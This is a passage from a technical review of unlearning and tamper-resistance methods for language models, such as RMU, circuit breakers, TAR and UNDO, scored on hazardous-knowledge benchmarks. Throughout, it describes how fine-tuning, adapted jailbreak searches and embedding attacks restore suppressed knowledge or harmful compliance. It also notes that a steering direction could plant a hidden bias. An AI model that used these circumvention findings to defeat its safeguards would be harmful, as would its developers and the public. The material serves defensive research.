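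For hazardous knowledge, Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding left NPO's WMDP accuracy at 28% and moved RMU's from 27% to 26%, although it had restored knowledge of the MUSE books in their own NPO experiment. *RepSelect* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on WMDP biology in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and rounding did not recover more than fine-tuning on relevant text for any of them. Suppressing a whole subject may require larger weight changes than suppressing a few books, and rounding would not undo those larger changes. For a developer of an open-weight model, compression is therefore an easy check to run before release, but recovery fine-tuning is the harder one to pass.

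## Changing internal representations

Representation-level methods compute the forget loss from activations partway through the network, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and ELM compute it from the model's output probabilities. If those activations no longer depend on a hazardous text's content, the later layers should lack the information needed to produce a correct answer.

### Pushing activations towards a random vector

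RMU, the best known of these methods, takes four steps.

1. Choose a layer. In Zephyr 7B, which has 32 layers, researchers often choose layer 7. Training changes only the weights of that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

2. Draw a random direction *u*. This is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each number in the activation, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. It stays fixed throughout training.

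3. On forget text, train the layer's activations towards *c* times *u*, where *c* sets the length of the target.

4. On retain text, train the activations to stay where the original model had them.

The loss adds the last two steps together:

L = average of ‖*h*(forget) − *c* · *u*‖² + α · average of ‖*h*(retain) − *h*_original(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and on some forget text it is (3, 1). With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 5, the target *cu* is (3, 4) and the squared error is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 4)² = 9. Training changes the weights to bring that error close to zero.

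The weight α sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the model's activations on retain text. Dang, Pham and colleagues set it to 1,200 in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). At that setting, changing one number in a retain activation by 0.1 adds 1,200 × 0.1² = 12 to the loss, which is more than the whole forget error in the example.

They also explain why a model treated with RMU often answers hazardous questions with nonsense. The later layers now receive nearly the same vector for every forget text, so their predictions can hardly depend on the text. The model also becomes less confident, and even its highest-scoring next token scores lower than before. RMU also blocks some automated jailbreaks that search for a useful string of characters by calculating how each change to the prompt would affect the answer. The activation barely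 responds to the prompt, so this calculation gives almost no guidance. However, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, adapted the search to RMU and found prompts that restored much of the lost accuracy.

### The original results

Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) was the method that Li and colleagues first published with WMDP in 2024. They told the model that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. Training moved forget activations in the direction of that difference, rather than in a random direction. The table gives their results, including scores on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality.

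| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B, CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B, CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

This was a large advance at the time. The best of three older methods lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 45.2%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points.

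RMU replaced the calculated direction with a random one. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues attributed the forgetting mainly to the length of the new activations, not to any particular direction. If the vector is long enough, whatever the activation held before has little effect. RMU performs about as well as CUT. In the runs by Dang, Pham and colleagues, it lowered Zephyr's biology score from 63.7% to 28.8% and its cybersecurity score from 43.5% to 28.8%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 56.8%.

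The direction is less random than it sounds, because all the numbers in *u* are positive. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two independent draws of *u* have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so RMU always pushes activations in roughly the same direction.

### Adjusting the target to the layer and the text

Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU with *c* fixed at 6.5 was effective in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but weak in layers 11 to 31. Activations in the later layers were already longer than 6.5 before training and stayed about the same length during it, and the forget loss did not converge.

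Their variant, Adaptive RMU, makes the target β times as long as the original activation. In the example, (3, 1) has a length of about 3.16, so β = 5 gives a target of length 15.8, or (9.5, 12.6). Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by 15.6 percentage points more than RMU in biology and 9.6 more in cybersecurity. At layer 7, where RMU already works, the gain was smaller. Biology accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, which is no better than guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. Adaptive RMU mainly saves a developer from searching for a new *c* at every layer, although they still have to choose β by trial.

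Both versions push on every number in the activation, including those that harmless text depends on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, try to spare these with a variant called SRMU. They average each number in the activation over forget text (*v*_f) and over retain text (*v*_r), and calculate

importance = log(1 + *v*_f / *v*_r)

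They then rescale the results so that the largest is 1. The target for each number is *c* times its importance, with a random plus or minus sign. Suppose two numbers average 4 and 1 on forget text, and 1 and 4 on retain text. Their importances are 1 and 0.14, so with *c* = 5 the targets have magnitudes of 5 and 0.7. Training pushes strongly on the first number, which is larger on forget text, and weakly on the second.

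Their harder test used retain text from the same field as the forget text. Li and colleagues had abandoned this setup because it retaught the model the unwanted material. The table shows Zephyr's scores with both kinds of retain text.

| Method | Retain text | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| RMU | Wikipedia | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
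| Adaptive RMU | Wikipedia | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| SRMU | Wikipedia | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| RMU | Same field | 48.5% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | Same field | 49.3% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| SRMU | Same field | 38.3% | 37.1% | 52.5% |

With Wikipedia as the retain text, SRMU hardly differs from RMU. With text from the same field, it lowers the biology score by ten points more than RMU does, but the model still scores well above chance and loses six points on MMLU. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe SRMU as remaining effective in this setting, which is generous. They tested only one model and measured only accuracy on these two exams. The importance calculation seems to matter, since MMLU fell to 51.7% without it even when the retain text was Wikipedia. The random signs matter less, because the scores barely changed when they used random positive numbers instead, as RMU does.

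### How the direction can change other behaviour

The direction may affect the model's other behavior even if it doesn't matter for forgetting. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They used half of the questions to train a linear classifier that tells true answers from false ones by their activations, and took the classifier's weights as a "truth" direction. They then unlearned the WMDP subjects by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations on forget text. The table compares the results for Mistral 7B with those from a random direction.

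| Mistral 7B | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 59.6% | 28.2% |
| Random direction | 25.5% | 53.6% | 28.6% |
| Truth direction | 25.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

Both directions removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge, but only the truth direction improved the answers to TruthfulQA. The opposite edit, training Zephyr to delete the truth component from its activations on forget text, lowered its TruthfulQA score from 39.0% to 26.1%. The choice of direction affected other behaviours too, including sentiment classification. The original Zephyr correctly classified 82.5% of negative sentences. This fell to 43.9% after unlearning with a direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment, and to 77.1% after unlearning with a random direction.

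None of these test questions is about weapons or hacking. The retain loss preserves activations only on Wikipedia text, so training probably also shifts them somewhat on prompts unlike either training set. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may also reflect the benchmark's style, because the truth direction came from its questions. The drop in recognising negative sentences is harder to explain this way because it is a loss of skill.

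Dang, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a developer could use this to make a model more truthful while removing hazardous knowledge, but someone could also use it to plant a bias that WMDP and MMLU scores would not reveal. They prove that a truly random direction is unlikely to cause such changes by accident. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, its cosine similarity with any given concept is between −0.05 and 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of RMU's *u* because its entries are all positive.

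### Circuit breaking

A developer does not have to specify where the activations should go. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, require only that activations on harmful text stop resembling the original ones. Their forget loss is

L_forget = max(0, cosine similarity of *h* and *h*_original)

In the two-number example, RMU's target of (3, 4) still has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original (3, 1). Circuit breaking would keep changing the activation until it was at right angles to the original, as (−1, 3) is. The activation can have any length, so there is no *c* to tune. When Zou, Phan and colleagues tried RMU's loss on their own data, training did not converge.

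They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters to reduce it. Training starts with all the weight on the forget loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss, until the two are equal at the end.

Zou, Phan and colleagues aimed to stop all harmful replies rather than remove knowledge of one subject. Models that already refuse harmful requests posed a problem, because their activations on such requests lead to a refusal rather than harmful content. The researchers therefore removed the requests from the training data and kept the harmful replies, so that the model processes the harmful content directly, as it would after a successful jailbreak.

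The tests used plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which had been used in training. Average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, while general ability fell by less than 1%. The method's main contribution was reducing compliance this much with so little loss of ability. Adversarial training, which trains a model against a particular attack, left another version of Mistral complying 31.7% of the time and made it worse at conversation.

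Later tests found circuit breaking less robust than first reported. One of the nine attacks adjusts the numbers that represent each input token instead of using written prompts. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that it succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached 100%. The attack requires access to the weights, so it is mainly a concern for open-weight models. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking.

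A company that hosts its model can get much of the benefit without editing the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful content from the activations and stop the reply. Across five kinds of test, this cut average compliance to 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breaking. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier, and anyone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

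### Why a small update can restore the knowledge

RMU changes three layers of a model and leaves the later ones unchanged, so those later layers can still turn a normal activation into a correct answer. The edit therefore works only as long as the three changed layers detect text on the topic to be forgotten and replace its activations. If fine-tuning weakens either step, the later layers again receive something like the old activations, and the model can answer without relearning any virology.

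Some information may also survive in the replaced activations, even when the forget loss is low. Suppose the target is (3, 4) and, after training, two different forget texts have activations of (3.02, 4) and (2.98, 4). The squared error for each is only 0.0004. But a later layer can still tell the texts apart if it subtracts 3 from the first number and multiplies the result by 50, which gives 1 for one text and −1 for the other.

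Simple attempts to read the answers from the activations have mostly failed. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of their CUT models to pick the right answers to WMDP questions, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Łucki and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of an RMU model directly into answers. The best layer scored 31.8% in biology, compared with 66.2% in the original model.

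Tests that modify the model can recover the knowledge that RMU suppresses. Published studies have used very little fine-tuning to restore most of the accuracy that RMU models lost, in some cases with text unrelated to the hazard. Łucki and colleagues also recovered the original biology score by altering only the activations, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, as with NPO and circuit breaking. The simple reading methods fail because RMU removes the knowledge from the activations that the model normally computes.

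In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model to make it misbehave. Training on the forget set teaches the model to associate words typical of that set with the target vector. One of these words in a harmless question can then trigger the same response and spoil the answer. This fits the experiment in which a question about forgotten facts made a model answer a neighbouring question worse. To prevent this, they add a little random noise to the activations on retain text during training, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. They report much steadier answers with no loss of forgetting. The method protects answers to harmless questions but does not make the forgotten knowledge harder to restore.

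The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes refusal training as similarly shallow. Latent adversarial training and representation noising are both meant to make deeper changes to a model's internal representations.

### Training under disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training targets the layers that RMU leaves able to use the old activations. At each step, a search program looks for a small disturbance δ to the activations that makes the model give the unwanted answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the wanted answer in spite of it:

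- δ = the disturbance no longer than ε that minimises loss(unwanted answer, given *h* + δ)
- weights = those that minimise loss(wanted answer, given *h* + δ)

In the earlier example, RMU moved an activation from (3, 1) to (3, 4). A disturbance of (0, −3) moves it back. If ε is 3 or more, the search can find that disturbance, and training then has to stop the later layers from turning (3, 1) into the hazardous answer. If ε is 2, training may never encounter the old activation, and the later layers may still be able to produce the hazardous answer from it.

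In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced this targeted form for several kinds of unwanted behaviour. Earlier versions searched for disturbances that made the wanted answer less likely, without aiming for a particular bad answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found it best to disturb four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit.

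In Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal experiments, one attack wrote the opening of a harmful reply and let the model continue. It succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B and 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding latent adversarial training and a related method that disturbs the model's input lowered this to 6.8%. The combination took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They also added latent adversarial training to RMU and to gradient ascent. They report that it improved the unlearning and that the models then needed substantially more examples to relearn what they had lost.

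### Adding noise at every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, edit the whole depth of the network. Their loss has three parts:

L = loss on harmless text + α · noise term − β · loss on harmful text

The first and last parts amount to gradient ascent with a retain term. The noise term compares the model's activations on harmful text at each layer with random samples from a normal distribution, and falls as the two become harder to tell apart. RMU moves the activations for all forget text to one point at one layer, whereas representation noising scatters the activations for harmful text at every layer, so that an activation's position doesn't reveal which text produced it.

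To test this, they fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and had a classifier rate the models' replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.74. Without the noise term, the defended model reached 0.70, so gradient ascent and a retain term alone gave almost no protection. With the noise term, the score reached only 0.12. The model also kept its general ability and could still learn harmless tasks.

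They then repeated the defence with some of the layers frozen, to find out which ones it had to change:

| Layers frozen while applying the defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.13 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 |
| No defence at all | 0.74 |

Freezing the early layers makes the defence fail, and freezing the middle ones removes most of its effect. This is the best direct evidence that depth matters. However, freezing only the last layer let the score rise to 0.67, even though freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include the last one, did not weaken the defence.

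The defence is also unreliable despite its depth. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat it, and that it depends on careful tuning. It withstood attacks using kinds of harm left out of the defence data when the examples came from the same collection, but it failed against harmful questions from a different collection. This is a serious weakness because attackers choose their own data. They also tested willingness to answer harmful questions, not specialised knowledge. When Proud and Fram applied the method to Perl programming, the skill collapsed within a single training step, and the model also got worse at a related programming language.

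### Finding the knowledge before deleting it

All of these methods specify what should happen to the activations, and training determines which weights change. If a developer knew where a model stored a capability, deleting only that part might remove the capability more completely and with less damage to the rest of the model.

One way to look is with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. In symbols, *h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the direction of a feature and *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is active. A developer can then "clamp" a feature that responds to hazardous text, which means replacing its strength with a fixed value *v*:

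*h*′ = *h* + (*v* − *f*ᵢ) · *d*ᵢ

If the activation is (3, 1) and the hazardous feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, clamping the strength to 0 gives (0, 1) without changing the second number. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that RMU's changes to the weights are hard to interpret and that RMU needs a lot of compute to train on forget and retain text. However, clamping is an extra step while the model runs and doesn't change the weights, so users of an open-weight model could leave it out, just as they could a detachable LoRA adapter.

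Other methods change the weights. PISCES, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, uses features to guide the edits. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components, in the hope that each does a separate job and a developer can delete one without disturbing the rest. Proud and Fram tested PISCES, two forms of parameter decomposition and a simpler method that resets the model's entries for particular names. None of the four clearly outperformed edits that don't try to locate the knowledge first.

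The clearest failure was adversarial parameter decomposition, which was tested on a 67-million-parameter model from the company Goodfire. An added training objective rewarded components whose removal would suppress one fact and leave other behaviour intact. None of the six settings tried on 34 facts worked, even on the facts used in training. Weak edits left the target fact in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The method sometimes selected the same components for different facts, which suggests that it had not separated them. The decomposition was run only once, so another run might work better.

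Targeted parameter decomposition did somewhat better on facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the components it found lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on neighbouring film facts fell. This was clearly more selective than deleting random components in one decomposition, and slightly more selective in the other. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but Proud and Fram did not check how much damage it had done by then, so the two figures cannot be compared fairly. The decomposition covered only ten of the model's layers and would have missed anything stored elsewhere. Proud and Fram did not test recovery, because their attack could not reverse even the RMU edit.

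PISCES gave the most promising result, but a control test left its cause unclear. Proud and Fram used PISCES on Gemma 2 2B to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of the Republic of Ireland. Recovery fine-tuning restored the knowledge in most of the comparable RMU models but not in the PISCES models. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features. Several of those models also resisted recovery, although the edits had removed less knowledge. The resistance may therefore come from the way PISCES changes the weights rather than from its choice of features. A general loss of the ability to learn does not explain it, since the PISCES models learned five of eight invented facts and the original model learned six. Proud and Fram call the control test inconclusive because there were too few random edits and they did not all cause the same amount of damage.

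In the last test, they looked for knowledge in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a model's input. They reset the embeddings of 140 names in another 67-million-parameter model, and its recall of facts about them fell to 6%. Copying in embeddings from similar models brought recall back to between 77% and 82%. The copied embeddings must have carried many of these facts themselves, rather than restoring access to facts kept in the rest of the network, because the same transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained without text about those names. The method is also impractical for current models, which usually split a name into several tokens that other words share. Only 1 of the 307 names they checked in Qwen3 had its own token.

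The models were small and the targets were isolated facts and well-known topics, so the results do not rule out better localisation in future. Proud and Fram suspect a more basic obstacle, that pretraining scatters related concepts across weights that many abilities share. If so, a finished model may have no separate part to find, and a developer who wants one would have to create it during training, as gradient routing does.

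## Making unlearning harder to reverse

A few hundred steps of fine-tuning undo most unlearning methods that are applied after a model is trained. Researchers have tried to slow the return of suppressed capabilities by transferring the model's remaining abilities to fresh weights, simulating attacks during training, and controlling where in the model unlearning takes effect.

### Copying a model that never learned

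Ideally, an unlearned model would behave exactly like one that never saw the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether identical behaviour would be enough. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on text in both languages by minimising

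D = Σ *p*_oracle(*token*) · log(*p*_oracle(*token*) / *p*_student(*token*))

This quantity is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and training brought it close to zero. The bilingual model then predicted Korean as badly as the oracle did. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a 300-million-parameter model trained to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

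Training a model to match the oracle's outputs does not favour weights without Korean, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. A model that already knows Korean can match the oracle through a small change that blocks this knowledge, like the "wrappers" in the counting experiments, and fine-tuning then only has to reverse that change. A model with random weights starts with no Korean and can learn almost none from the oracle's predictions.

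A developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers and trained randomly initialised students on their outputs. Many developers already use this process, called distillation, to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, a teacher made with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%.

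### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again, so Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), a version that needs less compute because it starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model.

1. Unlearn the capability with an ordinary method.

2. Copy the result, shrink its weights and add noise:

 θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · *N*

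3. Train the copy on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set.

*N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model, β scales it, and α sets the overall damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damage weakens everything in the network, including the hidden capability, but the repair restores only what still appears in the teacher's outputs. α mattered much more than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

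More damage made the model harder to retrain on the forgotten subject but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it. The compute figure counts training steps but not the compute used to run the teacher on each batch, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to each step, so the real saving may be small.

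The recovery test ran for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and reported the fastest recovery. UNDO does not train against any attack, so it was not tailored to this one. Lee and colleagues did not try rewriting the weights to speed up learning, as later work did with a model trained on filtered data.

The results were weaker on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 2B and had no access to its pretraining corpus. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used, and this repaired only light damage. At α = 0.25, the model lost about five percentage points on MMLU. At α = 0.6, the setting used in the smaller experiments, it never recovered and scored 25%, no better than guessing.

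The lightly damaged model relearned more slowly than its teacher in attacks of up to 500 steps that used several mixtures of text and question formats. But given its lower general ability, it had no clear lead over other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation and expect a company with its own corpus to do better. That is plausible, but the evidence for UNDO's full strength still comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

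### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a training method meant to keep unlearned knowledge from returning when someone fine-tunes the model. TAR starts from an unlearned model and repeats three steps 750 times.

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.

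2. Find the change in weights that would make the attacked copy less certain about the forget text.

3. Apply that change to the original model, together with one that preserves its other abilities.

If Δ is the change that the simulated attack made to the weights, the update is

θ ← θ − η · (λ_TR · ∇L_TR(θ + Δ) + λ_retain · ∇L_retain(θ))

λ_TR and λ_retain set the relative importance of the two goals. TAR treats Δ as fixed and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights. An exact calculation would trace how each starting weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much compute.

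Tamirisa and colleagues found that the defence depended heavily on the choice of loss. When they trained the attacked copy to predict the forget text badly, the model learned to make the attacker's loss spike for a few steps before it fell again. Training the copy to be uncertain instead, spreading its probability evenly over many tokens, eventually blocked the whole simulated attack.

The tests on Llama 3 8B used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. Most ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the attacks simulated in training, and many used data, optimisers or learning rates that training had not included. The scores after attack are averages.

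| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, undefended | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, RMU | 31.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| WMDP, RMU after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| WMDP, TAR | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also had failures that don't show up in the averages. Tamirisa and colleagues report uneven resistance to LoRA-style attacks and to some learning rates outside the training range. They think further training could fix such gaps, but any one that remained could be enough for an attacker.

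Later work adds to these doubts. Lee and colleagues note that a few of the original attacks on TAR fully recovered the knowledge. In their own experiments, they found no TAR settings that kept the model reasonably capable, though they spent limited time searching. Casper and colleagues observe that TAR and similar methods train against only a narrow class of attacks, and that models that resist longer fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

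*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, included a version of TAR that protects refusals. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. The attacks made every model comply with harmful requests, including the TAR model and others trained with circuit breaking or latent adversarial training. Each model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 out of 1, with no more than a 10% relative loss on a test of general ability. This is strong evidence against the refusal version of TAR, which was already weaker than the version that removes knowledge. In the original tests, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the refusal version and 72.5% against ordinary refusal training. The benchmark results do not show how the version that removes knowledge would fare under the same search.

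### Looking for a flat region

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares a model for small changes to its weights in any direction. Applied to unlearning, it looks for

weights θ that minimise the largest L(θ + δ), over all δ no longer than ρ

where L is the unlearning loss. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that most weakens the unlearning, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If the loss stays low everywhere within that distance, the model sits in a flat region and a small amount of fine-tuning should not restore the knowledge. This takes much less compute than simulating 64 steps of an attack, but it offers no protection once fine-tuning has moved the weights out of the region.

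In the language and arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues, SAM had weakened considerably by 500 steps. Results in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that SAM may also protect mainly against relearning from text the defender already has. Li, Wang and colleagues applied defences to six models that had never been trained on certain TOFU authors, then tried to teach the models about those authors. When the attacker used the same questions and answers as the defender, adding SAM to NPO reduced what all six models could reproduce after five passes over the data. On Qwen3.5-9B, the score was 48.1% with SAM and 66.7% without it. When the attacker used different facts about the same authors, SAM clearly helped on only one model and made results slightly worse on three. It also failed to help on WMDP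 biology, where accuracy after the attack was 38.5% with SAM and 36.4% without it.

### Keeping away from the main directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose a reason why relearning is so quick. They recorded a model's activations on forget text and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those activations varied most. A few main directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the main directions, and fine-tuning often reversed over 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

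Main directions carry what many of the texts have in common. Updates from different texts therefore push the same way and add up, while along minor directions they tend to cancel out. In a simplified model that treats the network as nearly linear, Xiao and colleagues derive

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ² · *T*)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, *T* is the number of fine-tuning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c*σ² is 0.05 for a main direction and 0.0005 for a minor one. After 100 steps, fine-tuning has reversed 99% of the change along the main direction and 5% along the minor one. The derivation assumes that the attacker's text has the same main directions as the forget set.

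Minor Component Unlearning subtracts the average direction and the largest components from each activation before computing the unlearning loss, so training acts mostly on what is left. It was combined with RMU and with "MLP Breaking", which makes the outputs of MLP layers orthogonal to their original values. It was also tested with an earlier technique, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes the main directions from the weight updates.

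The attacker had 80% of the forget set, and the test covered facts in the other 20%. The defender had unlearned both parts, so the method had already seen the attack text, but it did not simulate an attack during training. The two parts share very little information, so recovery on the test facts is good evidence that the model still had them. Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity test and 64.0% on the biology test.

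| Method | Cybersecurity | After attack | Biology | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

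By itself, the new method lowered the recovered score by only one to four points. CIR produced most of the reduction, and adding minor components to it lowered the score by a further three to six points, with MMLU within a point of the original. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points in cybersecurity. Half of that improvement comes from a higher score before the attack, so the recovered score is the fairer measure.

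A control experiment supports their explanation. With CIR, removing random directions instead of the same number of main ones left the recovered cybersecurity score at 37.6%, about the same as removing none. Xiao and colleagues also tested SAM and found small, inconsistent gains that often came with a loss of general ability.

### Blocking the gradients

Gradient sealing, the main subject of the paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, aims to prevent a model from learning something it may never have known. It relies on the gate in each MLP unit of Llama and Qwen models. The gate passes its input *u* through a function called SiLU, and the gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to SiLU's slope. The slope is 0.5 at *u* = 0 but has a magnitude of only about 0.0004 at *u* = −10. If forbidden text drives *u* far below zero, fine-tuning on that text hardly changes the gate.

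The gates are chosen by briefly fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and noting which gate inputs rise. The original model is then trained to make those inputs strongly negative on such text, using an ordinary unlearning loss and a retain loss as well.

The attacker trained on different data from the defender's, which makes the test more realistic. On TOFU, the attack made up to ten passes over 200 questions and answers. Sealing slowed learning somewhat in most models but gave no protection on Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 92.9% after five passes with sealing and 90.9% without any defence. This may be partly because the gates stay mostly open. In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average slope on the attacker's text by only about 23%.

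On WMDP, the attack ran for up to 150 updates of 16 examples each. After 125 updates, the sealed model scored 34.1% in biology, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. Plain RMU scored about the same as the sealed model, at 34.8%, even though RMU models had regained nearly all their knowledge in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues. The attack was therefore probably too weak to distinguish a durable defence from a fragile one.

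### Unlearning again after fine-tuning

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduce a method called K-FADE that does not prevent relearning but makes it cheap to unlearn again. Gradient ascent changes each weight according to its effect on the forget set. K-FADE also considers how sensitive the model's outputs on the retain set are to that weight:

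change in weights ∝ *G*⁻¹ · *g*

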